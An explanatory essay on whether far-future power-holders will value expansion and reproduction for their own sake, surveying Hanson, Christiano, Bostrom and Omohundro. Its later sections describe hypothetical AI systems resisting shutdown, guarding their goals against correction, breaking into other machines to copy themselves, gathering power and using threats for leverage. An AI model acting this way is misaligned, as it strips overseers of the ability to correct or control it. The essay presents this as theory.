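# Will those who hold power in the far future value expansion and reproduction for their own sake, or only as a means?

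## The question and the distinctions it needs

A power-holder is any actor that controls a large share of resources over a long period, such as a person, a family line, a church, a company, a state or an artificial system. Many writers on the long-term future expect its power-holders to have spread widely, perhaps across many star systems, because an actor that stays at home will end up with little compared to one that expands. These writers disagree about whether such actors will want growth or descendants for their own sake or only as a means to something else.

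The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem early, in *Evolved Preferences* (1997). He wrote that if people like us ran a rich and powerful future civilisation, they would share our values, and we would have a good chance of approving of their choices about space exploration, individual freedom or altering their own bodies. But evolutionary pressure might change the mix of values among our descendants. Such a change could matter a great deal, because an actor that spreads for the sake of something else will eventually use the worlds it takes for that purpose, while an actor that wants only to spread has no reason of its own to put anything in particular on them.

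### Expansion, reproduction and selection

Expansion is growth in the resources or territory that an actor controls. Reproduction is making copies, descendants or successors that carry on some of an actor's traits. Each can happen without the other, though they often occur together in nature and are easy to confuse.

An example in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, clearly separates expansion from reproduction. In the example, Stalin is able in the 1950s to upload his mind to a computer, or to train an AI that imitates him very closely. He would need no heir, so he could annex one country after another for a million years and still be one individual, which would be expansion without reproduction. As the essay points out, he could also copy himself until every member of the Politburo, the police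 and the army was Stalin. That would be reproduction on a large scale, even if the Soviet Union gained no territory.

Lineages can multiply without getting richer. If a farming family divides its land equally among four children in each generation, it has sixty-four heirs after three generations but no more land. In the extreme case, which biologists and economists call Malthusian, numbers grow until resources only just support them. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) gives bacteria and plankton as examples of organisms that already live this way.

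Reproduction, unlike expansion, also raises the question of which traits have to carry on. A reader replying to one of Hanson's later posts observed that nobody would be happy with a million children if the children were mindless frogs. Anyone who wants descendants has at least a vague idea of what makes a descendant theirs, which might be genes, memories, a creed, or a way of making decisions. A full description of the goal of making more copies therefore has to include what counts as a copy.

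Selection is change in the make-up of a population because some heritable traits spread or survive better than others. Most of the later disputes depend on some simple arithmetic. Suppose two groups start at equal size and one grows 1% faster than the other in each round of settlement. After 70 rounds it is about twice as large, and after 700 rounds about a thousand times as large. If both groups grow at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes. A small difference in growth can therefore lead to one group making up nearly all of the population, provided that the difference is real and the competition lasts long enough.

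Selection can act on the members of one civilisation or on whole civilisations. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), a forum essay on which values to expect among space-faring civilisations, draws this distinction, and its author expects selection within a civilisation to matter far more unless something freezes values early. The literature calls this lock-in, a state in which a set of values or a distribution of power has become very hard to change. One commenter on the essay argued that strong selection seems to need many diverse actors competing over a long period, with the winners gaining numbers or influence, a condition that enthusiasts for evolutionary arguments tend to overlook. He thought the pressure among humans competing for control of advanced AI was fairly weak so far.

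Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that values can come to dominate through faster growth in population or in wealth. These two kinds of growth can favor different values. A billion small actors who care only about offspring may make up nearly the whole population while a handful of large ones own nearly all the territory. Since the question is about who holds power, the relevant measure is wealth, and showing that keen reproducers will be numerous is not enough to show that they will be in charge.

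### Wanting something for its own sake

Intrinsic value is usually defined as the value something has for its own sake, and instrumental value as the value it has because of its effects on other things (EA Forum, *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* lists "in itself" and "as such" among the phrases philosophers use for intrinsic value. Moral philosophers mostly use these terms for what really is valuable. The dispute about the far future is about psychology, namely what an actor wants as an end, even if that thing is worthless, and what it wants only because it serves something else it wants.

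*A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen 1999) discusses a proposal to separate two ideas that the older tradition treated as one. A thing has intrinsic value in the strict sense if its value depends on its internal properties, and it has final value if it is valuable as an end. The distinction matters for copies in particular. Suppose someone wants descendants because they are *hers*, which is not an internal property of the descendants. If an exact duplicate of one arose by chance on the far side of the galaxy, it would have all the same internal properties, but she might not care about it. So she can want offspring as an end without valuing them intrinsically in the strict sense. Futurists rarely draw this distinction, and throughout the debate, to say that an actor values reproduction intrinsically means only that it wants reproduction as an end.

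Either expansion or reproduction can be an end or a means. Forethought describes people who might value reproduction as an end, wanting 2,000 identical blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, and others who might value expansion as an end, wanting to own more galaxies "just for their own sake, like collector's items". Reproduction would be a means for Stalin, whose copies in the Politburo would presumably be there to keep him in power, and for the altruists who, Forethought suggests, might choose to have more children because it helps them do good later. Expansion as a means is the most familiar case. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) sets out the much-discussed idea that artificial agents with a great many different final goals would find it useful to stay alive, keep their goals intact, and gather resources and information. Most of these count as power-seeking.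 The stock example is an AI whose only aim is to maximise the number of paperclips, and which would want many factories only because they help it do that.

One way to test whether an agent values expansion as an end or a means is to ask whether it would give up expansion if it could achieve its further goal anyway. The paperclip maximiser should agree never to acquire another factory if it were guaranteed all the paperclips it could ever have made. The collector of galaxies cannot be offered such a deal, because it wants the galaxies for their own sake. But such deals are rarely available, and as long as acquiring more territory is the best way to get more paperclips, the two will behave much alike.

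The question is about the values that steer choices, and asking those in power may not reveal them either. Hanson's *More On Evolved Values* compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose declared values serve more to impress allies than to guide decisions. If he is right, an actor might pursue descendants as its real priority and sincerely deny it.

A means can also become an end. A person who saves money in order to be safe may come to love the money. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values*, an online essay, calls this goal displacement and speculates that it happened to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose concern to preserve human identity and values would then have begun as a way of keeping power or leaving offspring. This is weak evidence, since it is one blogger's reading of another writer's psychology. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript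 of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), makes the more general point that actors who start to want useful things for their own sake may gain a competitive advantage by it. If so, a population that at first expands for some further purpose could come to value expansion for its own sake.

### Three groups at one star

Imagine three groups reach the same empty star system at about the same time. Group A wants more copies of itself. Group B wants many happy lives to exist, no matter whose they are. Group C thinks settling the system is right only if it happens through a fair procedure, such as an agreement among everyone with a claim.

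If A and B care about the final total, A has no good reason to start copying itself at once, and B has none to start founding happy towns. Suppose that a settled system can use its resources either to support a billion inhabitants or to send out ships that settle two more systems. If A copies itself straight away, it gets a billion copies. If it sends ships, and those colonies send ships in turn, then after ten rounds it has 1,024 systems and room for about a trillion. The same calculation applies to B, so both build ships. An observer who watched them for all ten rounds would see the same mines, shipyards and launches, and could not tell from these alone which was which. A fills its worlds with copies of A, and B fills its worlds with happy people, only when there is nothing left to claim or when claiming more would use more resources than it brings in. Across interstellar distances, reaching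 that point could take a very long time.

This calculation assumes that both groups are willing to wait, that neither changes its mind along the way, and that B's plans for the end do not slow it down at the start. It also treats A's ships only as transport. If the pilots are copies of A, then A gets some of what it wants in every round, while B gets little or nothing until the last, so A may find it easier to wait.

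C acts differently from A and B from the first day. Before it builds anything, it wants to find out who else has a claim to the system and how to settle the matter. If A and B have launched by then, C may have lost the system. C doesn't object to holding territory, and a fair procedure might award it a great deal. But it won't take the system in a way it considers wrong, even if doing so would make the total at the end larger.

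Group A also differs from the Locusts, a better-known example in this literature. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, invented the Locusts and contrasted them with the Eudaimonians, a civilisation that wants to fill the stars with good lives. Group B is roughly Eudaimonian. Locusts want to spread as fast as they can, whereas A wants copies. In Carlsmith's version, Locusts might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly faster. A would hesitate to do this because a burnt galaxy holds no copies. For the same reason, A and B could both gain from an agreement not to waste galaxies in a race, though the Locusts would have no interest in signing it.

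### Who expects what

Hanson is the main proponent of the view that reproduction will become an end in itself. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), he argues that evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants in the long run. He predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants, biological or artificial, will know explicitly that they value having more descendants. On this view, something like group A will hold power in the far future.

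Shulman and the AI researcher Paul Christiano are the best known for holding the opposing view that any ideology which cares about the future has reason to expand. If this is right, we can't infer a power-holder's ultimate values from its expansion, because both A and B would have expanded. If B keeps pace with A, selection favors neither, and the far future may contain them in roughly their original proportions.

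Process-focused views judge how things come about as well as what results, using standards of consent, rights, fair procedure or duty. They come from moral and political philosophy, especially the Kantian and libertarian traditions, rather than futurism, which may be why forecasts about power-holders often leave them out. But Carlsmith mentions them as a possible handicap, because a group that refuses to lie, cheat or steal may lose to one that is willing to.

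Hanson and Christiano disagree about less than it first appears, since both expect expansion. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* accepts that spreading is useful for almost any goal and calls it trivially true that some values lead to more spreading than others. It leaves open how large the difference is. That harder question depends on whether a group like B can match a group like A, and for how long it has to.

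### Prediction and evaluation

The claim that power-holders will value reproduction for its own sake is a prediction, and whether that would be good is a separate question. Hanson and Christiano mainly dispute the prediction. Hanson expects this outcome but does not welcome it, and he calls his conclusion one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. The only way he sees to avoid it is for a strong government of the whole civilisation to stop evolution or slow it drastically, and he thinks the drawbacks of that would be too great.

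Carlsmith also distinguishes might from right, but he allows that a world of power-maximisers could be less bleak than people assume. If any sufficiently intelligent and self-reflective mind is conscious, such a world would at least contain consciousness. He compares it to present-day nature, which people already disagree about. Millidge doubts the prediction itself. He argues that human affection and fairness came out of fierce competition, so it would be odd if more competition were bound to remove them.

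The two questions are connected only because people who think a future of pure reproducers would be terrible may try to prevent it. Carlsmith discusses bans on creating such actors, and a forecast that ignored such efforts would be worse. But an outcome being bad is no evidence that it won't happen, nor is an actor's success in spreading evidence that it deserved to spread.

Suppose A wins and a trillion copies of A spread across the stars. A is satisfied. B will want to know whether the copies are happy, and if they are, B may think things have gone rather well. C will want to know how A gained control of the stars.

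## The evolutionary case that reproduction becomes an end in itself

Hanson expects something like group A to hold power because evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, a premise close to textbook biology. In *On Evolved Values*, he reasons that creatures with brains act on what they believe and want, so over time their beliefs and wants come to serve leaving more descendants. He argues that if we can describe such a creature as an expected-utility maximiser, which weighs how much it wants each outcome by how likely that outcome is, then it should act roughly as if it had accurate beliefs and wanted more descendants than its rivals.

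He adds that the match holds only in the environments where the creature evolved. An ape with a sweet tooth and an ape that wants descendants will eat much the same meals where ripe fruit is the only sweet food, but different ones in a town with a sweet shop.

### From many desires to one

Hanson thinks humans are still at the sweet-tooth stage. We can think very abstractly, but we have hardly begun to think that way about our own values, which he describes as "a big mess of opaque habits and desires". The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates this in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). A man who simply wanted as many children as possible would donate as much sperm as he could to sperm banks, but very few men do.

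Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains how evolution, which selects by a single criterion, produced creatures with so many aims. Animals learned from rewards long before any of them could reason about the future. An animal can't foresee that eating fat now will help it live through the winter and breed in the spring, but it doesn't need to if fat tastes good. Brains acquired similar rewards for making nests, driving off competitors and helping siblings. When our ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get more of the same rewards, because that took a much smaller change to the brain than rebuilding it around one goal. *Fitness maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* treats the relation between evolution and animals as what economists call a principal–agent problem. A taste for fat works like the commission an employer may pay a salesman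 he can't watch all day, which makes the salesman care about sales.

Yudkowsky grants that a creature could want only to reproduce. It would eat because it had worked out that starved creatures leave no young, and it would give up sweets as soon as they harmed it. He allows that another billion years of natural selection might produce such a creature. But he also points out that biologists have understood the causes of reproductive success in detail for only perhaps fifty years, and that without this knowledge an agent that tried to maximise its reproductive success "would fall flat on its face".

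Hanson concludes that in diverse and changing environments, a simple, abstract desire for descendants will eventually guide action better than a bundle of habits. He expects those who have this desire to become more common, until our descendants know that they want more descendants.

Two hypothetical lineages settle one world after another. People in the first inherit urges that worked at home, such as staying close to kin and having fewer children when food runs short. People in the second want descendants and work out how to get them on each new world. On a world much like home, the urges work just as well and require much less thought. But where food runs short every winter and is plentiful again by spring, people with the urges stop having children every winter, while the planners learn to store grain. After enough unfamiliar worlds, the planners should have far more descendants, provided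 they reason well. If they often misjudge what leads to descendants, the first lineage may still do better.

Hanson's argument assumes that future minds will understand their circumstances and that those circumstances will keep changing. Both seem fairly likely for an advanced civilisation spreading into new places. He leaves open what he regards as details of the resulting desire, such as whether distant descendants count as much as near ones and whether it matters that one disaster could kill all of them at once.

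### What a small difference in growth does

Suppose that 100 people in a population of 10,000 have some trait that makes their numbers grow by 2% a generation, while the other 9,900 grow by 1%. The small group starts out 99 times smaller and gains on the large one by a factor of 1.02/1.01 in each generation. It draws level after n generations, where

(1.02/1.01)^n = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln(1.02/1.01) ≈ 466.

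When the fast growers catch up, each group has about a million members. After another 466 generations, the fast growers outnumber the rest by 99 to 1. If a generation lasts 25 years, catching up takes nearly 12,000 years. For software with a generation of one week, it takes about nine years. Bostrom thinks that a population of uploads, human minds running on computers, could double in days or less. If the fast growers' growth rate is only a tenth of a percentage point higher per generation, catching up takes about 4,640 generations.

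Hundreds of generations is a long time for one trait to stay useful. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi observes that technology now changes so fast that a practice that is advantageous at one stage has no time to become dominant before the next. He expects selection to become effective again if technological change slows down. Even before then, an abstract desire for descendants could have an advantage over something more specific, such as a fondness for farming, because it gives people a reason to leave the farm when farming stops being profitable.

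The calculation concerns behaviour, so it holds whatever the fast growers want. They might grow by 2% because they want descendants, because they love babies, or because they resist some disease. Even a strong desire for descendants isn't enough, since a clan that has it but is bad at raising children will shrink. Bostrom expects that if technology and society stayed as they are now, people would evolve preferences better suited to modern conditions. He mentions a direct preference for reproductive success as one possibility, but also a strong instinctive aversion to birth control, and a culture of large families that could spread faster than any gene.

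The philosopher Agnes Callard pressed Hanson on the difference between results and goals in *Purposes*, an episode of their podcast, Minds Almost Meeting. Round objects tend to end up at the bottom of a hill, she said, but the hill has no goals, and reaching the bottom is only the predictable result of rolling. Hanson answered that people, unlike rocks, have goals, and that the process that produced people also produced their goals. If rocks had goals, we should expect the ones at the bottom to have goals that send rocks downhill. He didn't think reflection frees us from this influence, because evolution will also have shaped the concept of the good that a creature uses when it steps back and asks what is good.

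Hanson's answer is correct but incomplete, because many different goals could lead to reproduction. One agent might value reproduction for its own sake, another might enjoy the activities that lead to it, and a third might reproduce to get something else it wants. His argument needs the further claim that agents who value reproduction for its own sake reproduce more reliably when conditions change. Whether selection can distinguish these agents from the others is disputed.

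### Mobs, governments, machines and teams

Hanson says his conclusion holds in any environment that allows enough selection. Suppose our descendants live among mobs that punish anyone who breaks their norms. People who please the mob will leave more descendants, so selection will favour pleasing it as a means of reproducing. Under a democratic world government that decides who may reproduce and how, selection will favour people who gain influence over the government. Under an autocrat, it will favour people who please the autocrat. The rules change how people get descendants, but those who have the most still come to predominate.

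This argument is more convincing about how people will behave than about what they will value for its own sake. If the autocrat scans people's brains and lets only those who sincerely love him have children, then after many generations the population will consist of people who love him. Someone who merely wanted descendants and flattered him to get them would have failed the scan. In a note added later the same day, Hanson concedes something close to this. He writes that there may be many possible equilibria (stable patterns in which each party's behaviour fits everyone else's), and that in some of them maximising reproduction might happen to maximise other values as well. He doubts that anyone could maintain the necessary conditions for long, and he thinks that such an equilibrium might itself drift.

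He applies the same argument to artificial descendants. Assadi describes how uncontrolled competition might shape digital minds that people can easily copy and modify. They would evolve to do their jobs better, which might make them more focused and more committed to work, or more afraid of underperforming. None of these traits is a desire for descendants. A firm might copy an accounting program a million times because it does the accounts well, and the program would spread without wanting to, as wheat has.

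A defender of Hanson could reply that the firm and its program reproduce together, and that the firm at least has to want the copies. Hanson argues that even if whole communities or work teams reproduce as single units, selection will favour those that value reproduction, both of the unit and of its parts. One reader objected beneath the post that human cultures have varied far more widely than human genes, and over much shorter times than evolution can explain. Hanson applies the same argument to culture. He thinks selection acts on bodies and cultural traits as a package, and that a package lasts only if its elements help one another to reproduce.

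Hanson gives the example of a woman who persuades thousands of people to wear purple but neglects to pass on whatever made her so persuasive. Purple may become more common every year, but if people like her are dying out, nobody will be left to promote it and it will eventually decline too. Hanson reasons in the same way about altruism. Someone who builds a useful bridge at the expense of her own lineage leaves fewer people inclined to build bridges, and he asks whether civilisation is better off with more such acts today and fewer later on. A person can decline to compete and pursue the values she has, but he says she must then accept that tendencies like hers will make up a shrinking share of future behaviour.

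The bridge example is less clear than the purple one. If a thousand children grow up wanting to be like the builder, the inclination to build bridges has spread even though her family has not. Hanson can count those children as part of her package, but then "more descendants" no longer means what most people would take it to mean.

### A formal model of selected preferences

Economists studied the selection of preferences long before Hanson's post. In *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, Hansson and Stuart (1990) modelled a population whose size depends on how its members live, and asked which preferences would survive. In equilibrium, every agent has the preferences that maximize its biological fitness given its resources, and the population is as large as the environment can sustain.

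These agents also follow what economists call the golden rule of saving. For a family dividing its harvest between food and next year's seed, the rule is to sow the share that lets every generation eat as well as possible. Jason Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, explains that this requires weighting every generation equally. Selected agents therefore act, in Hansson and Stuart's words, "as if they maximize the undiscounted sum of per-capita felicities" of present and future generations, where felicity means the satisfaction a person gets from life in a given period.

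Selection in this model produces people who care strongly about those who come after them, but their concern is for how well each generation lives. The result therefore supports Hanson less than it first appears to. An observer who didn't know the model would probably say that these people cared about their great-grandchildren's happiness, and wouldn't suspect them of trying to have as many descendants as possible.

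*Consumption and fitness* (Collins 2011) identifies the assumption that makes the two descriptions fit equally well, which is that consumption corresponds to fitness. If better-fed families always have more surviving children, someone who wants her grandchildren to eat well and someone who wants many grandchildren will make the same choices. Bostrom notes that couples in developed countries often have far fewer children than they could support, so the assumption fits present conditions badly. The prediction about saving doesn't fit very well either, since Collins reports that savings rates in developed Western countries are well below the golden rule, though rates in Asian countries come closer to it.

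According to Collins, Hansson and Stuart also argue that harsh environments select for a stronger preference for work and saving, so people whose ancestors came from different places may have different tastes. Hanson would expect this of creatures who still carry habits suited to one place. Hansson and Stuart's model does not cover his final step, in which a single desire replaces the habits.

### How selection reaches actors that do not die

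The power-holders of the far future may live for a very long time, and individuals don't evolve in the biological sense. If the uploaded Stalin of the earlier example ruled for a million years without changing, selection could not act on his empire's leadership from within. It could still affect who holds power, either by favoring some actors over others while each one's values stay the same, or by changing the values themselves as actors make copies and appoint successors.

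Assadi's account of the rise of farming has a parallel to each. Farming fed more people per acre, so when growing populations led farmers to fight hunter-gatherers over land, the farmers tended to win. Many hunter-gatherers died or had to migrate, and farmers took over their land. Others took up farming themselves.

Sorting would occur among a hundred immortal owners who started with equal holdings if one increased hers by 2% a century and the rest increased theirs by 1%. After 466 centuries she would own half of everything, even if nobody had died or changed their values. Bostrom distinguishes two ways the others could lose. They might run out of resources and go extinct, or they might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth.

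Sorting can only promote values that somebody already has. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some people alive today would upload themselves if they could, make many copies and give up leisure to get ahead. But if power passed early on to five actors who had no interest in descendants, sorting among those five would never produce one who did. Sorting also favours actors whose holdings grow, and holdings can grow without copies, as Stalin's did through annexation. Selection among such actors therefore favours expansion, but favours reproduction only to the extent that copies help them expand.

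Copies and successors give selection more variation to act on. Bostrom expects advanced actors to be able to prevent nearly all random copying errors by checking each copy against the original before running it. He is less confident about changes that come from learning, new mental abilities or combining parts of different minds. If some copies of an actor come to care a little more about making copies, and so make more of them, their outlook will spread among the successors even if the original would have disliked it.

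Bostrom also describes an effect that doesn't require selection. A power that expects to lose to more single-minded rivals may cut back on the things it enjoys before any rival arrives. Group B, for example, might postpone its happy towns and put all its resources into ships. An observer would think that competition had turned B into A, but B would still want the towns.

### What competition might remove

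In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom is mainly concerned with what competition might eliminate. He imagines uploads who start to buy abilities they once had themselves. An upload might, for example, use a specialised module to do its accounts instead of knowing arithmetic. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so standards spread. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, but more efficient competitors gradually displace them. Eventually there may be nobody left with a mind like ours, only modules and vast assemblies of modules. Such a society, whose members Bostrom calls the Mindless Outsourcers, could be rich and technologically advanced without containing anyone whose welfare matters.

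In another scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the winners remain conscious but have no time for anything we would consider worth doing. Uploads could multiply exponentially, but even a civilisation expanding in every direction at the speed of light would gain resources much more slowly. Without limits on copying, uploads would soon reach a Malthusian state of bare subsistence. Humour, games, music and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but they might not help in those conditions, where the fittest uploads might spend their lives on repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

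Bostrom thinks play and art could survive as display, as the peacock's tail has, but he gives reasons for doubt. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads don't need. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would get more reliable information than a dance provides, probably using fewer resources. Any display that did survive also need not be worth having. Chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed for prestige by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth.

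Bostrom doesn't claim that either scenario will happen. He thinks we have no strong reason to believe or deny that the future favours such outcomes by default, and he wants to undermine the comfortable belief that evolution tends towards things worth having. His scenarios also give Hanson less support than they may seem to, because in both of them competition has removed what we value without necessarily replacing it with a desire for descendants. The overworked uploads might want to finish the job, avoid dismissal or please a client. Assadi comes closer to Hanson when he considers the settlement of space. Agents who want resources for any purpose besides copying themselves might gradually lose to agents who use everything to reproduce and claim more space, and who might eventually own the universe.

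### Reproduction of what?

The reader who brought up the mindless frogs asked, "Reproduction *of what*?" in a comment on *More On Evolved Values*. He argued that whatever standard you use to decide that a creature is yours is a value above reproduction. He wanted to see honest and rational beings reproduced.

You can do well by evolution's measure without having children. As *Thou Art Godshatter* explains, a sister counts as half-related to you because she has an even chance of sharing any given genetic variation you carry. Whether machines could count as descendants is a harder question. Hanson has written that future human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants", and that natural selection favours instincts to side with one's descendants even when they are very different from oneself. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about memetics, the study of how ideas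 spread by copying, argues that he misses the basic distinction between inheriting genes and inheriting culture. A system trained on human writing inherits much of human culture but none of our genes. Someone who wanted her genes to continue and someone who wanted her ideas to continue could therefore disagree completely about whether to hand the future over to it.

Selection limits which ideas of a descendant can last. If a woman counts frogs as her descendants and fills every pond she can find with them, her project still ends with her, because the frogs won't grow up wanting to fill ponds. A desire for descendants lasts only if the descendants inherit it, along with enough ability to act on it. This requirement leaves many of their other traits open, including whether they are honest or happy. *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* argues that the more conditions we place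 on what we preserve, the less we should expect to succeed. A lineage that insists on honest descendants will lose ground if honesty slows its growth, but can otherwise keep that standard.

### Hanson's second thoughts

Hanson later changed his mind "somewhat" in *More On Evolved Values*. He still thinks it makes sense for agents to know, somewhere inside themselves, that they just want more long-term evolutionary impact, but he revised his view of the values they will profess. He compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, who would make a poor impression by announcing that they cared only about descendants.

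Professed values also help form coalitions. Allies help each other gain long-term influence, and Hanson says people show which allies they have chosen by declaring what they hold sacred. Different coalitions need different declarations, so highly evolved agents should profess a variety of values instead of one. He concludes that the values we should expect to see are closer to our present ones than he had thought.

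If actors still privately put descendants first, though, the revision may make little difference to how they use the stars. An actor that speaks movingly about justice while it needs allies may fill its worlds with copies of itself once it no longer needs allies. The revised prediction is also harder to check, because sincere believers and clever reproducers could profess the same values. *Recent Developments in Evolution*, an overview of evolutionary models in economics, raises a similar, general worry. Giving a good evolutionary reason for a taste ought to tell us more than that people have the taste, and it is not yet clear that it does.

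Much depends on how well allies can discern one another's real values. Hanson notes that the more closely others can monitor an agent's decisions, the less its professed values can differ from its real ones before someone accuses it of hypocrisy. Bostrom thinks advanced minds might be able to inspect each other directly and commit permanently to an alliance. If a coalition devoted to justice could inspect its applicants this way, an actor who wanted only descendants would have to change its goals or find other allies.

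## The case that any long-term goal calls for expansion

In the example of the empty star, group A wanted copies of itself and group B wanted happy lives, but both began by building ships. Christiano argued in 2013 that we should expect this of almost anyone who cares about the future. Whatever their eventual goals, such people have reason to stay alive, gather resources for themselves and their descendants, and defend what they hold. As group A takes one star after another, group B will take stars too, or join with others to stop A, instead of spending all it has on making people happy. That way, B will still have a reasonable share to spend later.

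Christiano disputed the common idea that competition must eventually eliminate empathy and leave only self-interest. He concluded that if humans ever build organisations or machines that can expand just because expansion is useful, natural selection shouldn't favour some over others because of their values. An actor who wants copies of itself would have no advantage over one who wants cathedrals. Selection would still work against actors who care only about the near term, so he thinks it favours patience.

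"At all" is a strong claim, because a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in growth can decide the outcome if competition lasts for thousands of generations. Two actors will grow at the same rate only if extra resources are about equally useful to both, both can work back equally well from what they finally want to what they should do today, and neither objects to any step of the plan.

### Why history looks different

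So far, the animals and organisations that have spread seem to have done so because they valued spreading itself, or something that led to it. Christiano accepts this and attributes it to how badly they reason about distant consequences.

Animals follow urges, such as the taste for fat, instead of planning for distant outcomes. According to Christiano, growth has depended on such urges only because nature couldn't produce creatures that plan far ahead.

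Christiano thinks organisations have a similar weakness. Those that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, while others struggle to grow in service of other goals without compromising their values. For example, the founders of a soup kitchen might start fundraising to open more kitchens because ten would feed more people than one, and find after five years that their organisation exists mainly to raise money. Families and foundations also pass on their values unreliably, because children and new staff have values of their own.

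Hanson, too, thinks humans have a jumble of short-sighted desires, so he and Christiano mainly disagree about what will replace them. In the earlier example of lineages settling one world after another, the planners who wanted descendants learned to store grain. A lineage that wanted to cover every world with cathedrals would also learn to store grain, because it would need to feed its builders. If it reasoned as well as the planners, it could have as many descendants as they did, at least until it started diverting resources to building the cathedrals.

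Christiano's view is hard to test, because his explanation implies that nobody has yet seen a competition among the actors he describes. One reader objected that humans would have to build such actors before much more selection took place, and that the ones we could build in time might be too inefficient to survive against messier designs. Christiano thought we would probably manage, and put his confidence between 50% and 90%. He also replied that a competitor who can't reason about the future would be weak in the long run, and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. This is a large exception, since it would have to happen only once.

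### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's convergent reasons

The idea behind the paperclip maximiser, that very different goals call for the same means, was already familiar from writing on artificial intelligence when Christiano made his argument. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

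Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. It will resist being unplugged, because it could then no longer play. It will protect its goal from tampering, much as a book lover would refuse a drug that made him want to burn books. It will also try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, which help with "almost all goals". And it will try to break into other machines and copy itself, even though it does not value reproduction for its own sake.

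Omohundro's argument applies to any system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and he also gives a reason to expect future systems to do this. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel, and others can take advantage of her. Economic competition and evolution select against such inconsistencies only once a competitor has found them, but a machine that can rewrite itself could find and remove them all in advance. If that is right, the capable planners in Christiano's argument might arrive quite soon after the first self-improving machines. The pressure to be consistent may be weaker than Omohundro thinks, though. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) points out that an agent who doesn't expect to meet a bookmaker cunning enough to exploit its incoherent beliefs loses little by having some,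 and saves the effort of sorting them out.

Bostrom's paper contains the best-known statement of this idea, which he calls the instrumental convergence thesis. He claims that several things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping its goals intact, resources, better thinking and better technology. He combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Even if a superintelligence wanted only to count the grains of sand on a beach, we could still predict that it would want resources.

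Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He remarks that we wouldn't normally say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, although doing so helps most of them avoid trouble.

Bostrom is most confident that expansion makes sense for a singleton, a superintelligence with no serious rivals. Once it can build a spacecraft that repairs and copies itself, it can settle much of the reachable universe by launching just one, so even a small benefit would justify the effort. He is more cautious about agents that lack this technology or compete with others of similar power. For them, expansion may use more resources than it brings in, and a late starter may find nothing left to claim. Bostrom adds that the possible existence of other superintelligences complicates their reasons for expanding in ways we don't yet fully understand.

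Christiano's argument applies most directly where Bostrom is cautious. Bostrom's lone superintelligence expands because doing so takes few resources, whereas group B expands because it would otherwise lose its share to A. B might therefore use a lot of resources to claim a star that it wouldn't bother with if it had no rivals.

In both arguments, an actor has reason to preserve its goal, and its own survival matters only as far as it serves that goal. Bostrom notes that software agents could easily switch bodies or make exact duplicates, so keeping a particular body running may matter little to them. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives an extreme case in which the less capable of two AIs with the same goal may conclude that it should destroy itself so that the stronger one can control the universe. An actor that wanted copies of itself would be much less likely to reach that conclusion.

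### Copying a rival's strategy

An actor with strong reasons to keep up with its rivals may still be unable to. Christiano later addressed this problem with the strategy-stealing assumption, which he named after an argument about games in which an extra move never hurts. In such a game, the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself.

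Suppose that AIs with goals nobody else shares control 1% of the world's resources, and humans control 99%. Christiano's assumption is that for any strategy these AIs could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence is influence they can decide how to use later, which matters because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the AIs, and each group does as well as the AIs do, humans should end up with about 99% of the influence. The researcher Jessica Taylor had made this symmetry argument earlier.

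The assumption is easiest to believe for ordinary ways of getting rich. If an AI makes money by running a mine, humans can run one in the same way and pay the profits into a different account. Some strategies work only for large groups. Favouring partners who share one's values, for example, helps a minority much less because it has few such partners.

Christiano considers the assumption a good enough approximation to start from, but lists eleven ways it could fail. Some depend directly on what the competitors want. If 1% of the world threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half, the other 99% can't copy the threat, because they would hate to carry it out. If the AIs spend everything on influencing the future while humans spend only a tenth of what they have, the AIs' share of influence rises from 1% to about 9%. Christiano thinks this would be a one-time advantage, and that the majority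 might win some of it back by taxing savers.

A reader used a duel between two cowboys to illustrate another problem. Slow-Finger Bob isn't worried, because he plans to steal his opponent's strategy. But that strategy is to shoot first, so Bob is shot before he can copy it. Another reader replied that the assumption only requires an equally good strategy to exist from the start, and doesn't recommend waiting to copy the other side. This is right, but it helps only people who know they are in a duel. The assumption therefore suits a slow, visible competition, such as settling empty star systems, much better than one that somebody could win by a surprise attack.

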